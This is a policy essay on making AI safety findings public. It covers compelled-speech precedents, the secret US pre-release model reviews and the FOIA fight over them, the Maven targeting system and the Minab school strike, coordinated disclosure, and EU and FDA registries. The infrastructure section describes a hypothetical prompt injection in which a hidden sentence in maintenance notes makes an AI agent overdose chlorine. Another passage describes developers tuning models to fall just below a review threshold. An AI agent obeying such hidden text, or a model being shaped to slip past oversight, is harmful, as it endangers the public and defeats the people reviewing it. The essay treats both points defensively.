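*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015) is an especially close comparison. A federal rule made companies investigate whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court left most of the reporting system in place but struck down that statement because it forced companies to imply that their products were morally tainted. "Not independently found safe" has the same form, and a developer could object that it implies danger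 when perhaps nobody has tested the system.

In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court held that California's required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate was not purely factual and uncontroversial. California required the warning because the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but most other regulators disagreed. The state had offered to let sellers name the agency and mention the disagreement, but the court still ruled against the warning. An AI developer could make the same argument whenever qualified evaluators disagree about a model, which may be often.

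Frameworks and risk assessments raise a different problem because they contain the developer's own opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means, and found these parts of the law probably unconstitutional. A developer might argue that its view of catastrophic risk is also an opinion on a disputed public question.

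A state could reasonably reply that preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason for disclosure than informing the public about content moderation, and that a safety assessment concerns the developer's own product. Illinois's audit may also be easier to defend than a judgment about a model, because it checks whether a company followed its written procedures, which is largely a factual question. The developer can also publish its own response next to the report.

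The precedents give lawmakers a reason to prefer evidence to verdicts. "Dosewell gave dangerous answers to 9 of 1,000 questions about children" is a factual statement, although experts might dispute some of the grading. "Dosewell is unsafe for children" depends on how much risk someone considers acceptable. A law requiring the first statement would be easier to defend, and that statement would give parents more information.

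Lawmakers could reduce the problem further by having the auditor send its report to a state agency to publish, so that the developer would not have to say anything about its own product. Sending documents through an agency is not enough by itself, since the social media companies in *X Corp.* also had to file their reports with the state, but those reports contained the companies' own views rather than an auditor's. The developer could still object to handing over trade secrets, and the law would need to let it ask for redactions before publication.

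## Why are US government reviews of AI models secret?

Since June 2026, the US government has published almost nothing about its reviews of American AI models. Part of the reason is that a presidential order classified the tests of models' hacking abilities. Officials chose to keep the rest secret when they told the federal testing centre to stop publishing its assessments and refused to release the review's rules, which one official had described as unclassified. The First Amendment would not prevent publication, because a government that tests models itself can publish the results without compelling any company to speak.

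There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, but few of them apply to the rules.

### What the order classified

On 2 June 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. The agencies included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

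The first was a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", the kind the government wants to examine before release. Officials may share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for telling the public. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI systems by risk are public.

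The second was a voluntary framework that sets the rules for the government review. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together to receive it early. The order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the models that developers hand over. It does not classify the framework or require anyone to publish it.

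The order also rules out compulsory licensing, so developers can decline the review. Nobody has to announce whether a review took place. The classified tests cover only hacking, so even if the government published every result, the public would not learn from them whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI. That agency, the NSA, knows a great deal about hacking but does most of its work in secret.

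### The testing centre stops publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the federal testing centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

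The centre was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May its director, Chris Fall, had announced wider testing agreements with developers and described the centre's work as "in the public interest", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department removed details of its agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, as Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

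The Associated Press was still reporting in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Pausing while agencies carried out an order had sounded temporary, and the order's 60 days ended on 1 August.

The halt coincided with the government's most drastic intervention so far. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau relied on its power over exports, which it had never before used to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). At first, only trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and the government did not say who they were or how it had chosen them. The bureau lifted all controls on 30 June.

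The testing centre appears to have examined the model only days before Anthropic took it offline. According to Transformer, the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Without the centre's report, the public could not judge either the ban or the decision to lift it 18 days later.

### An exception for Chinese models

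The centre did publish at least one more assessment after the June instruction. In July, the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute released a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cited this evaluation in an August letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing a different kind of finding, on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its own AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study these and publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

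An American could therefore read the government's view of a Chinese model's hacking abilities but not of Fable 5's. One explanation is political, since a bad report on a Chinese model would not embarrass officials in Washington. But the two cases also differ in practical ways. Kimi K3 is an open model that anyone can download and test, so secrecy would protect very little, and the centre did not need Moonshot's goodwill to get access.

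Officials publicly reported that a powerful model had weak safeguards against cyberattacks, even though criminals could download it at the time. That makes it harder to argue that results about hacking are always too dangerous to publish.

### The rules companies could not photograph

On 3 August an official announced that the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time, but the official would not say what was in it or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that policymakers had expected to see details because the order did not classify the framework. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

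The next day White House staff went over the framework with invited companies. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the staff did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies essentially had to rely on memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies they would know one when they were making it.

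Some of the contents leaked. During a review, the government would store models under high security, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. Axios also reported that officials from several parts of the administration would take part and had encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

The final text had no process for companies to tell the public when a model causes harm before its release. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed weeks earlier, was this kind of incident.

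### Objections from left and right

Members of both parties asked for more openness. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 30 June about the testing centre's halt in publishing research. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full letter. Budd supported the NSA's role and asked only that the centre publish "to the extent possible". He wrote that the centre's earlier reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

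Khanna was blunter in his August letter, which asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt, the removal of the testing agreements from the website, and the departures of two directors in four months. A Senate letter the same month asked for a public framework written into law and an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Officials regularly split documents into unclassified and classified parts, and they could have done the same with the framework.

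The Cato Institute accepted that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but saw no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It also asked whether victims can sue a developer that makes a false safety claim if the government still approves the model. A court would find that hard to answer without knowing what the government had checked.

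The coalition of 28 groups that wrote to President Trump on 9 September was unusually broad. It included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which generally oppose regulation, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which generally favour it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups argued that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could entrench those companies' models at the expense of smaller developers. They added that Congress could not sensibly write its own rules for frontier AI without seeing the rules already in use.

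The members of this coalition have opposite fears about the review. Adam Thierer of R Street told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*), while safety advocates worry that the review is too weak. If the rules were public, people could judge which fear was better founded.

### Sixty pages withheld

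The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed its Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It wanted the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part and the criteria for giving organisations early access. It said in its complaint that it was not seeking the classified tests or thresholds.

Protect Democracy also asked the court to make the government hurry. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that new models were already passing through the review, so a victory after years of litigation would come too late to inform decisions about them.

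In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied for all four agencies in the lawsuit. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of withheld documents:

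| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government offered the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, which the June order had called for as a clearinghouse for fixing software flaws. The index did not list any such terms.

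**Exemption 1** protects records that officials have properly classified in the interests of national defence or foreign policy. The government said disclosure could reasonably cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, or with the decision to show the framework to company staff. Perhaps the official was mistaken, or the document quotes part of the classified threshold. The government may also have classified it later, which its rules sometimes allow. If only some passages are classified, the Act normally requires the government to release the rest, but the government replied that it could not reasonably separate anything.

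**Exemption 3** covers information that another law keeps secret. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects what companies tell officials about cyber threats and defences. That protection would fit a developer's warning about a software flaw much better than it would fit rules the government wrote.

**Exemption 4** covers confidential business information, and the government has a stronger argument here. It said that the names of the trusted partners came from developers' confidential customer lists, which competitors would want to see. But it did not claim this exemption for the framework.

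**Exemption 5** protects certain privileged communications, including lawyers' advice, discussions that lead up to a decision, and communications with the president. A draft order with notes on legal authority is a typical example, but a finished framework is not, because it records a decision and companies outside the government have seen it. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge rejected a claim of presidential privilege and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on development aid that officials had distributed widely. The framework is similar if it really is unclassified.

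A more recent case helps the government. In *Leopold v. Department of Justice*, decided in January 2026, a court allowed the department to withhold all of a monitor's report on how well the bank HSBC was preventing money laundering. Foreign regulators had sworn that releasing even a redacted version would upset settled expectations of confidentiality, and the court accepted that this would make bank supervision less effective. FOIA Advisor explains that the court did not consider the risks of helping criminals, harming competition or discouraging employees' candour sufficient reason to withhold the whole report, because redactions could reduce those risks.

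This suggests that the government would do better to argue that publication would destroy trust than that it would help attackers. However, the HSBC report was a finding about one company, while the framework is a set of rules. The Act also has an exemption for bank supervision but none for AI, and companies have had only a few months to form expectations about the framework's secrecy.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by 6 November, and none appears to have followed since.

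### The government's case

Defenders of the secrecy have mentioned national security and said that the framework is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. The administration has not published a full defence, but it could make a good one.

Published test results can help attackers. If the government found that a model can break into the control systems of water plants, publishing the finding would warn the plants, but criminals would also learn which model to steal or misuse. They could act the same day, while a small utility might need months to repair its systems.

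Developers also give the government early access only because they trust it with unreleased products. They could lose their lead over competitors if those products leaked. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *New AI Executive Order* that confidentiality protections will be critical to developers, partly because they worry about public disclosure requests.

The most serious argument for secrecy is that if the government published bad results, developers who expected them could decline to be reviewed. Officials would then know least about the models that most worried their makers. Keeping reviews secret protects people better than publishing them if it keeps developers taking part and gets dangerous faults fixed.

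These arguments apply differently to the findings and to the rules:

| Reason for secrecy | Findings on a model | Rules of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use the information | Strong for technical details, especially before repairs; weak for a general result | Strong for test questions; weak for procedures |
| Developers must trust the government | Strong before release; weaker for tests of a product already on sale | Weak, because the government's procedures are not a developer's secret |
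| Developers could refuse to take part | Strong, though companies also want good relations with the government | Weak; secrecy may itself discourage companies from joining |
| The document is still changing | Does not apply | Weak, because the government could publish dated versions |

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Similarly, a driving examiner can keep the test route secret and still publish what a driver must do to pass.

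The threshold for a covered model is a harder case, because a developer that knew the exact score could train a model to finish just below it and avoid the review. But the order lets officials share the assessments with developers, and only developers could exploit the threshold this way, so hiding it from everyone else does not solve the problem.

The names of the trusted partners may deserve more protection than the rest of the framework. A list of hospitals and utilities with early access to a powerful hacking model would show thieves where to look for it. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would not create that risk, and would help the public judge whether the government was favouring its friends.

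Secrecy can even discourage companies from submitting their models for review. Semafor reported concerns that companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they knew too little about what they would be joining.

The government also has more influence over developers than the word "voluntary" suggests. A source told Axios that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The June export controls showed Anthropic and its competitors how quickly the government can act against a model. A leading American developer seems unlikely to abandon the review because officials published a one-page summary, although a small foreign developer might.

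The argument about early access does not apply to tests of models that anyone can already use. US regulators buy cars, crash them and publish the results without needing the manufacturer's trust. The testing centre could likewise examine Fable 5 as an ordinary customer and publish what it found. This would be less informative than a review with full access, but Anthropic could not prevent it by declining to take part.

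### Moving closer to the White House

By October the centre had its present name, CAISSI. That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where officials make decisions about AI.

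In the November story carried by ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre reported informally to the White House. Critics feared that the administration might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

Both outcomes are possible. The centre's tests of Anthropic's model seem to have had little influence in June. The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and Fall resigned in July. The head of its parent institute has run the centre since.

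But the move would give officials who shape the administration's AI policy direct authority over the people who test the models. Cairncross's office also withheld the 60 pages. If it suppressed an awkward test result, the public would have no obvious way to find out.

Public results would be particularly useful now because the administration relies so much on companies' promises. In September Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they kept to the pact.

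### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation and has no direct regulatory powers, but some of its findings reach the public. Transformer reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre.

The American testers may still have found problems that developers fixed without mentioning them. Money may explain some of the difference. The Associated Press put the centre's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer put it at $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. By its count, the British counterpart had almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff.

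Close ties to government do not seem to explain the secrecy of US reviews, because the British institute publishes findings about AI models even though it works with people who have access to secrets. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to work at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. The institute also works with the country's cyber security agency.

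The British practice is also evidence against part of the American argument about trust. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a government institute access to their models and then told the public about weaknesses it found. A developer can fix a fault before describing it, which reduces the risk that attackers will exploit it.

Readers cannot tell which of the institute's findings a developer has left out of its system card. The institute publishes some work itself, including the joint assessment of Kimi K3. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and Anthropic refused one such request this year.

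## How would the rule differ for defence, infrastructure and everyday systems?

In all three settings, whoever is responsible for an AI system can usually tell the public that someone independent has assessed it and, in general terms, what they concluded. The settings differ mainly in how long the details need to stay secret. An army may have to protect them for years, a power company only until it has repaired any faults they reveal, and a pharmacy hardly at all.

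### One model in all three settings

Soldiers, engineers and ordinary customers can all use the same model at once. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration, while defending Elon Musk's data centre in a federal lawsuit, disclosed that it had used his company's AI to enable strikes on Iran. Members of the public use the same company's Grok as an everyday chatbot.

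A *model finding* describes what a model can do and how often it fails in tests. A *use finding* addresses whether a system built around the model is safe enough for a particular job. It has to cover the data people feed into the system, the staff who check its output and how much time they have, and what happens when they miss a mistake.

Suppose an evaluator finds that the model behind Dosewell puts a false statement into 1 in every 500 summaries it writes. A pharmacy chain uses the model to draft leaflets, and a pharmacist reads each one before it is printed. A water company uses it to summarise maintenance reports, and its engineers have a day to notice an error. An army uses it to summarise the intelligence on 1,000 possible targets in a day, and can expect about two of the summaries to contain a false statement. The error rate is the same in all three cases, but only the pharmacy chain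 could call its use safe with much confidence.

The reverse also happens. A model that never made a mistake would still produce a dangerous summary if someone gave it a seven-year-old report.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) argues that tests of a single model can miss risks that arise when models work together. Models increasingly do so, calling on each other and sharing tools and data. De Mooy wants the government to extend its reviews to the whole system and to hold accountable whoever assembles and deploys it.

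An evaluator should publish one finding about the model, which every deployer can rely on, and each deployer should add a finding about its own use. A deployer that published only the evaluator's finding would not show that its own use had been found safe.

### Defence: keep the technical findings secret

De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that the government has good reasons to examine powerful models before release and to classify some of what it learns. But she would limit the secrecy to specific technical findings. The existence, duration and outcome of a review would be public. At a minimum, the government would publish:

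- yearly statistics on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended;
- an unclassified summary for Congress;
- a prompt notice, with reasons, whenever a review led to a restriction.

Each review would end in one of five ways: the developer could proceed, proceed with conditions, release the model to a limited group, wait for a fixed period while officials gathered more evidence, or face a restriction under a named legal power. If officials did not decide in time, the developer could release the model. An agency that failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. If the lapses continued, Congress would reconsider whether to keep the review.

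This would be a large improvement on the secrecy that has surrounded the government's reviews since June. Its weak point is the statistics. Knowing that, say, 18 of 20 reviewed models proceeded would help Congress judge the programme, but a hospital still would not know whether officials had reviewed the model it uses. De Mooy suggests letting companies announce that their models have completed the review, but the public would then depend on developers to volunteer the information. The government could solve this by naming each reviewed model once it goes on sale.

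De Mooy's main precedent is export control. For decades, the US government has published the technical limits above which a product may need a licence, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip. Companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy would have officials publish similar limits for AI models and keep the tests secret.

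The comparison works better for chips than for hacking. An engineer can read a key length off a design, but nobody knows how well a model can hack until someone has trained and tested it. Several laws instead use the amount of computing used in training, because it is easier to know in advance. De Mooy warns that a computing threshold is also easy to evade. A developer can plan its training to stay just below the threshold, better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and further training can add new abilities without crossing it. She therefore treats a published threshold as a reason for officials to look more closely, and wants them to be able to revise it.

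A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* addresses two other weaknesses of Executive Order 14409, one of which is that the National Security Agency both helps write the classified tests and decides which models meet the threshold. The memo would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests instead. These are nonprofits with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. For each standard, they would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The agency's director would still make the final decision, and the reports would stay classified.

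The other weakness is that nobody outside the process knows how an organisation becomes a "trusted partner" with early access to a powerful model. By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations had access in August. The memo would have the US standards agency, NIST, publish criteria after a period of public comment. An applicant would need:

- an important role in critical infrastructure and a specific purpose for the model;
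- enough security to protect it;
- a benefit to the public that matches its own commercial advantage;
- a log of how it uses the model.

The memo cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US cyber security agency CISA set up in 2021 without publishing clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later asked for clearer rules. Writing criteria for trusted partners would cost about $2.5 million, compared with $30 million to $75 million for the research centres' first year of testing.

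Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, the public would learn who qualifies for early access, but not whether a model passed. De Mooy's plan would make more about the outcome public but does not provide for an outside tester. The government could adopt both plans.

### Maven and the school at Minab

The Maven Smart System is a harder test for these proposals because people are already using it in a war. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over as the main industry partner after Google withdrew, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The software combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, suggests targets, and lets officers plan strikes in minutes instead of hours or days.

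The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Maven, and 13,000 within a month. One of the first day's strikes hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian officials say it killed more than 175 children and teachers.

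Press accounts broadly agree that the underlying error was in US databases, which still listed the school as a military building. It stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, though a wall appears to have separated the two by 2017. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

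The accounts differ about the part that AI played:

- In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials blamed the people who had compiled the target list. Software that compared old and new satellite images, or simply searched the internet, might have prevented the strike.
- In July, CNN's sources described repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to check old intelligence again. Officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
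- In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven. According to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, some users had expected the software to flag out-of-date records, though it is unclear why.

The July and September accounts are hard to reconcile. If the system displayed warnings, users had little reason to assume that a lack of warnings meant the record was current. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a different program, or only some staff saw them. To prevent another strike like this one, the software needs warnings if it had none. If people ignored the warnings, commanders need a rule that stops a strike until someone has dealt with them.

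Even the role of Anthropic's Claude, which Maven uses, is unclear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. Since the strike, the company has added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies.

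Software can work as designed and still be unsafe given how people use it. Palantir may well be right that Maven worked as designed, but an assessor who had watched officers at work might have noticed that they expected a check that did not exist.

The assessor would also have had to count the staff working to prevent civilian harm. The Pentagon's teams for this had shrunk by about 90 per cent in recent years, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. Working round the clock, that person could have spent about 86 seconds on each of the first day's targets. According to Torpey, nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

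### What the Pentagon has released

By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings, although it had some of the basic facts much earlier. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial internal investigation found in early March that US forces were probably responsible.

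More than 120 House Democrats asked in March what role Maven had played, and have had no public answer. In July a group of senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent a repeat. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing, but Bloomberg's sources said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg story, which said advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. If that is right, national security does not explain why publication would wait until after the elections.

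In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. President Trump had suggested in March that Iran was responsible, and later said that nobody might ever be able to say what happened.

The US military has published this kind of finding before. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Less than seven months later, with American forces still in the country, the military released a redacted investigation report of more than 3,000 pages.

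De Mooy designed her rule for reviews of new models, but it would also work well for an investigation like this one. The Pentagon would have to say whether a US missile hit the school, whether the target record was out of date, whether staff ignored warnings, and what has changed since. It could still withhold what its satellites can see and how it chooses weapons.

Her rule would have done much less to prevent the strike, because the reviews examine models. Thirty days of testing Claude's hacking abilities would not have uncovered an old entry in a military database. The same is true of the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, although its research centres have the necessary clearances and could assess Maven if the Pentagon asked. But the Department of Defense pays for the centres and uses Maven, so they would be independent of Palantir but not of the department. An inspector general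 or a congressional committee would need full access to their reports.

The military could also help by publishing the checks a target must pass before anyone approves it. According to The Decoder, one process for checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command used it before the attack on Iran.

Publishing statistics would require better records. Airwars, an organisation that investigates civilian deaths, reports in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) on a US strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. An official had said that AI helped to identify the targets hit that night. A military spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI in the targeting, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among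 those the official had described.

Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the number of strikes aided by Maven's algorithms in Iraq and Syria is still classified. If the military cannot connect particular deaths to AI use, even officials with full access cannot tell whether the software makes such deaths more or less common. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. A rule for defence should therefore start by requiring commanders to record when AI contributed to selecting a target.

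The best argument for military secrecy is that enemies can read whatever a government publishes. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 per cent overall for human analysts. An enemy could use an up-to-date version of those figures, broken down by weather and terrain, to decide when to move its missile launchers. De Mooy's rule would rightly let the military withhold such figures.

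Minab involved a fixed building and an old record. An enemy that learned how old the records were might hide troops in buildings listed as civilian. That danger shrinks once the military has updated the records, so it justifies delaying publication until then.

### Infrastructure: tell the operators first

Computer security researchers already have a way to decide when to publish dangerous findings. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the people who can fix a flaw learn about it first and the public learns the details later:

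1. A researcher privately reports the flaw to whoever maintains the software.
2. The maintainer prepares a fix, sometimes with a public agency such as CISA coordinating the work.
3. The maintainer releases the fix, and operators install it.
4. The researcher publishes the technical details.

A deadline stops the maintainer from using the arrangement to keep the problem secret. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives maintainers 90 days. If they fix the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. In 2025 it also began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. The public learns early that a problem exists, as it would under De Mooy's rule, and gets the technical findings later.

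An early leak can undo this arrangement. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in software that runs thousands of companies' websites, and news of it leaks a week before the fix is ready. Attackers then know where to look, and until the fix arrives, operators can only leave their systems exposed or take them offline.

Taking a system offline is a tolerable response only where people can manage without it for a while. A broadcaster could close its website for an afternoon far more easily than a water company could switch off its pumps, so a leak would harm infrastructure operators more than most.

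AI makes early announcements riskier. Once attackers know that a widely used product has a critical flaw, they can use their models to search for it, even if the notice contains no technical details. If many people could find the flaw quickly, the coordinator may have to delay even the first notice until a fix is ready. It should then publish the date of the original report, so that outsiders can see how much time passed before the notice.

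The method can also cover faults in an AI system itself. Suppose a water company's AI agent sets the chlorine dose after reading engineers' maintenance notes. An independent evaluator discovers that a sentence hidden in a note can make the agent add far too much. The evaluator tells the water company and the vendor on the first day, and the vendor warns every other customer. The companies stop the agent from changing the dose while the vendor fixes the fault. The evaluator publishes the finding once the fix is in place, or after 90 days.

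A software maintainer can often fix a fault by correcting one line of code, but nobody can identify the part of a language model that makes it follow a hidden instruction. Retraining may only make the fault rarer, and copies of an openly released model stay in circulation. The fix may therefore have to be a permanent limit on what the agent is allowed to do. If so, the public should know about the limit, because it is the main reason to consider the system safe.

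When a finding concerns a model that could attack infrastructure, the flaws are in the systems of thousands of operators, and someone has to decide whom to tell first. The Federation of American Scientists' criteria for trusted partners matter because a small rural utility missing from a secret list would learn of the danger at the same time as its attackers.

A regulator or coordinating agency can check whether the secrecy is still necessary, since it would know when the evaluator reported each flaw. It could publish the number of findings past their deadline, without naming the sites at risk. Under the EU's more cautious AI Act, vendors of high-risk AI for critical infrastructure register it with national authorities, and the entries do not appear in the EU's public database.

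### Everyday systems: publish almost everything

The EU database covers other "high-risk" uses of AI, including in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Vendors must enter what their system is for, a short description of the data it uses and how it operates, where it is sold, and its instructions for use. Public authorities must register their use of such systems and summarise any assessment they have made of the effects on fundamental rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027.

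The database will usefully list which systems exist, but it will be a poor substitute for independent findings, because for most of these uses the vendor checks its own compliance with the Act and the entry does not have to include test results. An applicant could look up the program that rejected her and learn its purpose, but not how often it makes mistakes.

Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure part of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. Vendors can leave the description of the data and operating logic out of these entries, and police forces and border agencies do not have to add the summary of effects on rights. The supervising authorities can demand further documents, but only if they know what to ask for.

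Agencies have good reason to keep secret any details that would help someone evade a border check, but much less reason to hide that they use AI to assess asylum claims, or whether anyone independent has tested it. Asylum seekers often cannot choose another system, and a wrong answer could send them back to danger. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a military targeting system would not appear in either part of the database.

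The United States publishes more about AI medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a public list of more than 1,000 that it has authorised, and summaries are available for most of them. Most reached the market because the company showed that its device was substantially equivalent to an existing one. The company usually writes the summary and supplies the evidence, which the agency reviews without testing the device itself. This is more than a self-report because the agency can refuse authorisation, but readers still depend on what the company chose to measure and describe.

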